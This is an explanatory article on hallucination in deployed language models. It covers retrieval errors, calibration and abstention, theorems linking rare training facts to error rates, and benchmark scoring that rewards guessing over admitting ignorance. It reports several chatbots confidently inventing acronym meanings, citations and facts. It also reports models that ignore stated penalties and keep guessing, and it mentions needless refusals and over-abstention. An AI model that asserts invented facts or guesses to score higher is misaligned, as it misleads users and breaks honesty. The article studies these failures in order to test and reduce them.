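# Hallucination in deployed language models: why answers are not grounded and how testing before release can catch it

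## What a hallucination is and how a deployed system produces an answer

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when the model presents it as fact but it is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Hallucinations also occur in the products that companies build on these models, where people rely on the answers for their work.

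On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong, and Claude's does not fit the letters. One real meaning is Pangenome Graph Builder, a program for comparing collections of genomes, according to *PGGB on Biowulf*, a page for users of a computing cluster at the US National Institutes of Health. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

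An older Claude model made up different answers, "Pacific Gas and Electric Company" and a non-existent "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", according to Horokh and Rizzo (2026) in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT.

### The path of an answer

A developer trains the model before anyone asks it a question. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Applying this predictor repeatedly, each time to the text so far, already produces a crude chatbot. Post-training then refines the chatbot with example answers, ratings and rewards, partly to make it hallucinate less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent writing. It can learn spelling well from such examples,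 but not a stranger's birthday, and Kalai and colleagues use this difference to explain hallucination statistically.

The deployer, the organisation that builds the model into a product, adds the rest of the system. Suppose the product answers staff questions from a store of company reports.

The model first receives the deployer's standing instructions, which users normally never see. These cover tone, length and what the model may answer from. They can cause problems if they demand an answer every time, which leaves no room for declining, or if they don't specify whether to follow a supplied report or the model's training when the two disagree. Stricter wording helps only partly. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot evaluation, used questions that the supplied material covers only in part. Once the instructions confined models to the material, the main remaining failure was an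 answer that got the covered parts right but added an unsupported claim without flagging it. A reader of such an answer cannot tell which sentences came from the source.

The user's question comes next, and it may itself contain a falsehood. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example in which a user places Freedonia, the fictional country of a Marx Brothers film, on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The system has retrieved an encyclopedia entry that identifies the country as fictional, but the model still answers "Freedstadt" and adds a population of two million.

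Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages and placing them in the model's input. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system of the kind companies now use and traced its errors stage by stage. Software first cuts each document into chunks and picks out those closest in meaning to the question. A second model then reorders them, and only the top-ranked chunks go to the model that writes the answer. In one case, the cutting removed the sentence that identified a company's new platform as an online booking service, and the system replied that the reports did not specify the platform. This was a needless refusal rather than a hallucination. In another case, the system should have declined to answer, because none of the stored documents showed where a firm called Retail Emporium lists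 its shares. Irrelevant chunks that mentioned New York ranked highly, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange". The documents can also be wrong or out of date, but Leung and colleagues do not include this fault in their classification.

Instructions, question and chunks now form one long input, and the model continues it one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

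p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. No factor measures whether the finished sentence is true or whether a chunk supports it; truth and support affect the result only as far as training has tied them to probability. So a model can make an error at this step even when the documents answer the question. Leung and colleagues' system wrote up a history of Parkinson's disease for a hospital patient who had been generally healthy before his symptoms began. An error also becomes part of the input for everything the model generates afterwards. Using *HALLUHARD*, a test built on multi-turn conversations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found more hallucinations in later turns as errors carried forward.

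Some systems check a draft answer before anyone sees it. In one simple check, the model answers twice and the system declines to answer if the two answers disagree. This check can't catch an error that the model makes the same way both times. Kalai and colleagues tried it on 4,326 factual questions. With GPT-5, their scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. Right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%.

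Last, the product displays the answer, often with links. A link beside a sentence looks like support whether or not the linked page contains the claim. Fan and colleagues show a model citing the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for the statement that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but SimpleQA was designed to have questions whose answers do not change over time. Web search only partly fixes this. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references on the benchmark's research questions from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. The product can also make an answer misleading if it trims the text to fit a small box and cuts the words that expressed doubt.

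How much each stage contributes varies from system to system. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) examines one system that searches in several rounds. Of the system's failures, 32.5% began in retrieval, 31.0% in generation despite correct evidence, and 12.0% in the handling of the question, often because the system accepted a false premise. The stages are less separate than these figures suggest, since an early error tends to cause later ones, as Leung and colleagues observe of their own categories.

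### One question, four kinds of answer

Liu and colleagues use the question "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" (Jon Fosse) as an example. Small changes to it show the difference between four things that people often confuse.

A model with no documents answers that Haruki Murakami won. That is a false answer.

Now suppose the deployer gives the model an essay on Fosse's plays that never mentions prizes, and tells it to answer only from the essay. The model answers that Fosse won. This is true, but the essay does not support it. Even so, a system that fills gaps this way will sometimes fill them wrongly, and the user cannot tell when. In one of Leung and colleagues' cases, the documents covered a company in 2018 but did not mention fundraising. The system reported that the company had raised no funds that December, which may or may not be true.

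If the essay wrongly names Murakami as the winner and the model repeats it, the answer is false but grounded, meaning that an identifiable source supports it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests this situation by replacing the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, then shuffling the passage among four others that held no answer. The correct response was to decline to answer, but prompting small models to do so failed. Correcting the document is more dependable than relying on such a prompt.

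Finally, the model may reply that the essay does not identify the winner, which admits doubt without asserting anything false about the prize. Vague phrasing is different because it can accompany a false claim. ChatGPT sounded cautious when it said that PGGB "can stand for different things", but it still presented an invented expansion as a common one. For this reason, Liu and colleagues want evaluators to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", and they would score a hedged claim only where it can be proved wrong, as with a stated probability of 70%.

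Researchers disagree about which of these answers count as hallucinations. OpenAI uses the term only for plausible statements that are false. Fan and colleagues define it only by lack of support, so by their definition a model that repeats a faulty document does not hallucinate. Research on automatic summaries has long counted any addition that the source does not support, even if it is true. Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false according to a chosen reference and mark the rest "unknown", so they would not count the claim that Freedonia has two million inhabitants. A deployer has reason to prefer a broad definition that includes both false and unsupported claims, because either can harm users.

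Even when using the wide sense, evaluators need to decide which source takes precedence. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a model that replies, when a user asks where Holmes lives, that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply would count as an error in a test of summaries but not in a test of general knowledge. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state what counts as true, what information the model had, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They argue that without these details, it is unclear what a claimed 40% reduction in hallucinations means.

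### Abstention and calibration

To abstain is to decline to answer or to say that one does not know. It gives every factual test three outcomes where people tend to expect two. OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA show how much that matters:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

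The table also shows why a hallucination rate needs a stated denominator. As a share of all questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate is 26%. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, instead divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, which would give 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. The best models of late 2026 do far better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the test, 4%, so when it did not give the right answer, it nearly always declined to answer. Models still have gaps in their knowledge, and the highest accuracy on the test is 68%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.1.

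*Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models declined to answer less often when given retrieved text, and that all of them answered wrongly in many cases where the text did not contain enough information to answer. Those models are two years old, so the finding is better treated as a reason to test today's systems for the effect than as a measure of them.

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Forecasting the long-run average every day would be calibrated, but it wouldn't be useful. Calibration does make abstention useful, because a deployer can sensibly have the system decline to answer below some level of confidence only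 if that confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration can also be easier to achieve than accuracy. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### When to test, and who tests

Testing a candidate model before building the system shows whether it can do this task with these documents. The deployer has to run this test, because only the deployer has the documents and knows what users will ask. The trial questions should include some that the documents answer only in part and some that they do not answer at all. Published scores help narrow the choice of models, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an earlier edition of the same test, advises choosing by use case rather than general performance where knowledge matters. Developers also test their models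 before release, and some bring in outside evaluators, but these tests and the published scores give a deployer evidence about only the model, which is one component of the deployed system. The AI Security Institute, METR and other external evaluators tested Anthropic's latest models before their November 2026 release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

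Testing before release should cover the finished system, from its standing instructions to the text shown on screen. A test of the model alone would not have revealed the missing booking platform in Leung and colleagues' system, because the software that split the documents had removed the answer. The deployer's engineers can run these tests, but they need subject specialists to recognise fluent answers that are wrong. Where an error could do serious harm, there is a good case for an outside auditor with no stake in the launch date.

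Any change to the model, the prompt or the documents calls for another round of testing, and even a repair can break something. For example, Leung and colleagues note that larger chunks keep related sentences together but mix topics, while smaller chunks separate topics but split related sentences. The deployer should rerun the earlier questions and compare the results. This is simple enough when its own staff made the change, but harder when the developer updates a hosted model or a colleague in another department replaces a policy document without thinking of it as a software change. Somebody has to be responsible for noticing these changes and for updating the answer key along with the documents.

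### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical arguments can show which errors training will tend to leave behind, under stated assumptions, and why common scoring methods reward guessing. Experiments test whether real models work that way. Some researchers look inside a model for signs that it lacks an answer, and others change its training or its documents and observe the effect. Benchmarks compare models on the same questions, which helps most when choosing a model before building a system. Their results depend on who or what marks the answers, so it matters how often automatic checkers are right and what human specialists catch that the checkers miss. The popular advice to treat a model like an entry-level employee can also be tested, because it assumes that the two make similar mistakes. Audits of systems already in use can measure the rate of errors that remain. Case reports sometimes record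 what a deployer tested before launch and what it left out, though they cannot supply an error rate.

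## Mathematical arguments: rare facts and the reward for guessing

Training a model only on true statements would not stop it from making things up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for facts that follow no rule, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can abstain. They also argued that models keep guessing after post-training because most tests award points for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance. The first argument consists of theorems about pretraining, while the second combines simple arithmetic with an unproven claim about how companies develop models.

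### Turning a generator into a classifier

A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above some cutoff and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues set the cutoff at 1/W, where W is the number of plausible but wrong statements. They then imagine testing this classifier on a mix of statements. Half are valid statements, each appearing in proportion to its frequency in the training text, and half are wrong statements picked uniformly at random. The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the classifier sorts incorrectly. The generative error rate is the probability that the same model produces a wrong statement when it writes.

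Theorem 1 ties the two rates together. For error-free training text and any model at all:

generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/W − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of the training text above it.

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half test. Each wrong statement that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2W) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/W, more than twice as much. The classifier also errs by rejecting valid statements, whose share of the test is half their share of the training text. A calibrated model puts about as much of its output below the cutoff as the training text has there. Valid statements can account for only a little of that output, because there are at most V of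 them and each has a probability of at most 1/W, so wrong statements must make up the rest. The two correction terms in the formula account for any difference between the model's and the training text's shares below the cutoff, and for the valid statements the model generates there.

The bound can be very close to the true error rate, as an example with one birthday shows. Suppose the training text omits a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and cannot abstain. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the real date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its error rate is 50%. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

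A model that always replies "I don't know", which counts as valid, never makes an error. The theorem still holds because all of the model's output lies above the cutoff and none of the training text does, which raises δ to 1. A model can escape the bound only if it stops imitating its training text.

Pretraining makes that escape less likely. If a model put too much total probability above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down would lower its training loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fits this account. In the curves that Kalai and Vempala reprint, its confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning.

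### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues work out how often a model must get such facts wrong. They assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. The training text contains answers to some questions, "I don't know" for others, and nothing about the rest.

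If no training example answers a question, the model's output cannot depend on the right answer, so the proof can treat that answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The classifier then does no better than chance and gets half of the relevant test items wrong. The factor of two in the theorem cancels this half, so the model's error rate is at least about as large as the probability that the next example answers a question that training left unanswered.

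Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that a new example contains a fact absent from the training set. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it from the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If one example is removed from the training set, its fact is missing from the remainder only if it appeared nowhere else. The share of such examples therefore shows roughly how often a new example would contain a new fact.

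Kalai and colleagues call the share the singleton rate. It is the number of questions that exactly one training example answers, divided by N, the number of training examples. Their Theorem 3 holds with a probability of at least 99%:

generative error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and the 2 stands for the two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention.

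For birthdays, W is 364. Suppose that there are 100 million training examples and that 20% of them are singletons. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. In the third, the natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4 and the square root is 10,000, which gives 145.5/10,000, or about 0.0146. The bound is therefore 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%, minus δ. A companion result shows that an efficient algorithm can build a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20.1% in this case, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. That model memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text would and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers.

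Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because a calibrated model abstains at the rate found in that text, regardless of which facts it has learned. More data may not help either, because in many collections, as Kalai and Vempala note, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. In their hypothetical example, half of all posts about who ate what and where are one-offs.

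The usual summary, "20% singletons, so 20% hallucinations", leaves out corrections that can make the bound much weaker. With one million training examples instead of 100 million, the bound in the birthday case falls from 18% to about 8%, and with 100,000 it drops below zero. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so the term 2/W equals 2, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. The theorem also assumes that questions come up as often as they did in training. A deployer whose users ask mostly about obscure people or one-off events would face a harder mix of questions. The theorem further assumes that answers are evenly random, which exaggerates the error on many real questions. An employer or a home town, for example, is easier to guess than a birthday because some answers are far more common than others. Other simplifications, such as assuming that the training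 text contains no errors, make the bound too low.

### Experiments on the singleton relation

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) is the main empirical test. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the previous one. The facts were entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each entry was repeated to raise the share of facts that appear once from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the share of generated statements that were false rose almost linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

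An error rate of 50% when every fact is a singleton is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The experiment supports the trend more strongly than the formula. Each model learned from 10,000 statements, and at that size the third term of Theorem 3 subtracts 0.90 from the bound. The equivalent term in Kalai and Vempala's older bound, 7/√N, subtracts only 0.07. Miao and Kearns chose not to fit exact coefficients because these varied with the model's type and size and with the data.

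The same study also tested the calibration term by making models deliberately overconfident. T5-Small, a small transformer, was fine-tuned on invented biographies, with 5% of the examples repeated ten times late in training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on prompted questions stayed about the same. The drop is what the theory would suggest, since a model that gives up calibration can hallucinate less. The theory does not predict what happened in two versions of GPT-2, where late repetition increased hallucinations and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%.

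These models are small, date from 2019 and 2020, and learned short, tidy facts. The paper's listed reviewers have the same initials and affiliations as Kalai and Vempala, so the test is less independent than it looks. No comparable test here covers a frontier model's pretraining, where an experimenter would have to count how often each fact occurs in trillions of words.

There is also evidence that missing facts explain only some hallucinations. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that between 16% and 47% of the hallucinations of instruction-tuned models occurred while the model gave substantial probability to the right concept. The share rose with model size. A count of rare facts in the training text would not explain those errors.

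### Letter counting and invented references

Some errors occur on questions with a clear pattern because the model is poorly suited to the task. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it cannot directly see the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

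The theory covers this case by considering the best classifier that a given family of models can supply. If even that classifier is often wrong, every model in the family must generate errors. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, are an example. They choose each word from the previous two, so after either "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", they must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" based only on "out of". If both sentences are equally common, a trigram model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

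The singleton theorem does not explain invented references. Authors publicise their work, so an article's title tends to appear on home pages, in CVs, in indexes and in other articles' bibliographies. Few titles should therefore be singletons, and the bound for them should be near zero. Yet fake references have been among the most notorious hallucinations, and lawyers have paid fines for submitting invented cases. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity, since a model must encode much besides titles. Both explanations are plausible, but neither follows from the theorem. If either is right, looking references up should help, even in a database built only from the training text.

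Kalai and Vempala make a similar distinction for answers that should rest on a supplied document. They see no clear statistical reason for a model to add claims that the document lacks, because a system able to check claims against the document could filter them out. A company that builds a product on its own reports therefore can't treat unsupported additions as an unavoidable result of rare facts.

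A model may also err because it repeats a falsehood from its training text, or because a question is unlike anything in that text. It may also err on a problem that no feasible computation can solve, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, where the right reply is "I don't know."

### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models discourages this. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero. An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and on average it scores better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. The same applies to a system with web search when the search finds nothing.

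The traditional remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let p be the probability that an answer is right and L the penalty for a wrong one. Answering is worth p − L(1 − p) on average, and abstaining is worth 0. Answering pays when

p > L/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the threshold t. With a penalty of 3, it is 75%. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because a guess would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average. Penalties of 1 and 9 give thresholds of 50% and 90%. (In OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the argument, the penalty for the 75% threshold is misprinted as 2.) An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by awarding t points for an abstention. At 60% confidence and a threshold of 75%, answering scores 0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0.75.

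Few of the tests that developers publicise work this way. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential ones. Their selection combined tests from two well-known leaderboards with SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors and 3 or 4 to an answer that does not help the user, so "I don't know" may score below a hallucination. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not measure how often a model hallucinates, because a model that always answered wrongly and always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

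The review shows what the tests reward, but not that they cause the guessing. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise scores at every stage, from choosing data to choosing which model to release, but they do not measure how much this changes a model's behaviour. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point to a more direct route through training. A widely used form of reinforcement learning gives a model 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the training reward itself encourages guessing, regardless of how leaderboards score answers.

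Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* places the reward for guessing even earlier, in pretraining, arguing that predicting the next word is guessing and that wrong guesses go unpunished. This is only partly right, because pretraining scores all of a model's probabilities and heavily penalizes near-certainty in the wrong word. For an unknown birthday, the best-scoring prediction spreads probability evenly over all the dates. The falsehood arises when the system picks one date and prints it. Pretraining could be changed to penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong word, but Vempala told IBM, for *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, that this might have other undesirable consequences.

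### The consistency experiment

To illustrate the incentive, Kalai and colleagues asked whether a developer who cared only about benchmark scores would want to adopt a simple safeguard. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and then checked whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

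They scored the models with and without this check, first without mentioning the scoring rule and then with the rule stated after each question. Each cell below shows the average score without the check, followed by the average score with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
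| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy. The check cut errors in all four models, but it also discarded some right answers, so accuracy fell every time. A team that judged the check by accuracy would reject it. Once the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every score.

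Two details limit this conclusion. The second column shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even when the model isn't told about it, so the penalty reverses the incentive there without a stated rule. In the third column, the check is a different procedure. A rule without penalties instructs the model never to abstain, so the system had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in that column come from having two attempts, not from abstaining.

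Stating the rule is still useful because it separates what a model knows from how readily it guesses. In Kalai and colleagues' own run, as in OpenAI's figures, o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, by 20.6% to 16.0%, while abstaining far less. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini barely changed, at 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, knew slightly more.

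### Whether models follow a stated rule

The proposal assumes that a model told the penalty for an error will act on it. The four models in the experiment did so to a degree. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues got a worse result when they tested 11 frontier models from 2025. They told the models that each wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and used questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that never abstains and gets one question in ten wrong scores an average of −9.1 per question. The type of question may explain some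 of the difference from the SimpleQA experiment, since a model can more easily recognise that a name is obscure than spot a mistake in its own reasoning.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) showed that a model can abstain more often without following the rule for when to abstain. Moon tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain when its probability of being right is below a given threshold and states the credit for abstaining. In the main set of 12 model versions, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average abstention rate at a 75% threshold was 20%. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised it to 91%. But with that line, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at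 the stricter threshold. On about 40% of the questions, one model made decisions that were impossible under any consistent use of the rule, such as abstaining at a lenient threshold but answering at a stricter one.

The models may have failed to act on the threshold because they could not estimate how likely they were to be right. Moon ruled out this explanation by stating the probability in the prompt. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means acting exactly on it, the 12 versions still averaged 0.037.

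In other experiments, too, wording affected models more than stakes did. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from multiple-choice questions, offered 4 points for a right answer and varied the penalty from 0.5 to 2. According to Moon, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told that 10% confidence was enough to answer. Abstaining too often is the opposite error to guessing too often, and it means a deployer loses useful answers.

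A deployer who puts "answer only if you are 90% sure" in the standing instructions may therefore get more abstentions without getting a 90% standard. The instruction needs testing at several thresholds, on questions with known answers. Ordinary software can also apply the threshold. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, used already marked questions to convert the reply into a probability, and released only answers above the threshold. The threshold now had an effect, with the system answering 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The system clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 50%. But it did worse than that line at 75% when the marked questions came from a general trivia set and the live ones from a set that includes many obscure subjects. The marked questions have to resemble the ones that users will ask.

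Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, and they could measure whether a model, without being told, treats a wrong lift capacity as worse than a wrong acronym. There is no agreed scale for such harms, so Kalai and colleagues prefer to state an arbitrary penalty openly.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

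In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat the truth as a computable function that gives the correct output for every input, and define hallucination as any model output that differs from the function's. Results from learning theory show that no model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver will be wrong on some inputs. Xu and colleagues extend this conclusion to the real world, which is more complicated than their formal one.

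OpenAI replies that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Its preprint gives the simple example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. If a hallucination is any output that differs from the true function's, then "I don't know" counts as one wherever the function has an answer, and the program that gives this reply to most questions hallucinates constantly. Most users would recognise a different definition, that a hallucination is something false asserted as fact, and by that definition the program does not hallucinate. Xu and colleagues have shown that no model can answer everything correctly, which OpenAI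 does not dispute.

People also confuse whether hallucinations exist with how often they occur. Kalai and Vempala point out that most models give every string of words some probability, however tiny, so strictly speaking they all hallucinate with some probability. Users notice the rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility result but deny that it explains the errors people meet in practice. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position in between, arguing that some baseline of hallucination is guaranteed and that all-or-nothing grading makes it worse.

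*Innovation* (2026) makes explicit a limit of Kalai and Vempala's framework, which counts as a fact anything the source of the training text could produce and has no separate notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate, in this sense, whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia omits. The bound on falsehoods therefore depends on the idealisation that everything in the training text is true and nothing outside it is.

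The singleton bound also does not apply directly to the products people use. It covers calibrated models, and post-training makes models less calibrated, partly to reduce hallucination. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a finished assistant, and the low rate of Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis's recall test does not contradict it. In practice, the bound helps deployers choose test questions. A pretrained model has the least evidence about facts that its training corpus probably mentions only once, such as a detail in the minutes of a town meeting, so deployers should check that post-training has taught the model to abstain on them.

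However, abstaining can make a model less useful. Other theorists, whose work OpenAI's preprint summarises, have proved that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The program with the database and the calculator does the latter, so it is useless for most questions. This limitation matters less in a narrow product. If staff ask only about company reports, a system can decline everything the reports do not cover and still do most of what they want.

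## Experiments that look inside the model

The theorems treat a model as a source of probabilities, regardless of how it computes them. Other researchers have examined models' internal activity to see what differs when a model invents an answer. In the best-known result, a Claude model declined by default to answer questions about people. A familiar name suppressed that default, even when the model lacked the requested fact. Later studies of smaller models support parts of this account but also show that some of the evidence for it is weaker than it first looked.

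### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer reads and adds to. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. Layers also contain neurons, units that each output one number. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern across many numbers that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. One common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state h from a few entries in a large dictionary:

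h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each a measures how active that feature is. Most values of a are zero on any given text. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

A simpler experiment is to train a probe, a classifier that reads the model's hidden states. Researchers collect hidden states from questions that the model got right and wrong, then fit the probe to separate the two groups. If it works on new questions, the hidden states contain information that predicts errors. The model may not use this information, however, and the information may come from the question itself. Kazei (2026) points out in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that if a test mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the training data ended, a probe could score well just by detecting that a question mentions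 2025. Kazei therefore credits a probe only with the margin by which it beats classifiers that see only the question.

An intervention changes the model's internal activity while keeping the question the same. Researchers can add a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state, replacing h with h + αd, hold the feature at a chosen value, or remove it. If the model then declines a question it used to answer, the edit caused the change. A probe can't establish causation, because whatever it detects might accompany the behaviour without producing it. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore treats a successful probe as identifying only a candidate place to intervene. Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough edit can produce behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

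### The familiar-name account

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable replacement for part of the model, made up of 30 million features, and traced how those features influenced one another on a particular prompt. They treated the resulting diagrams as hypotheses and tested them by altering features in the original model.

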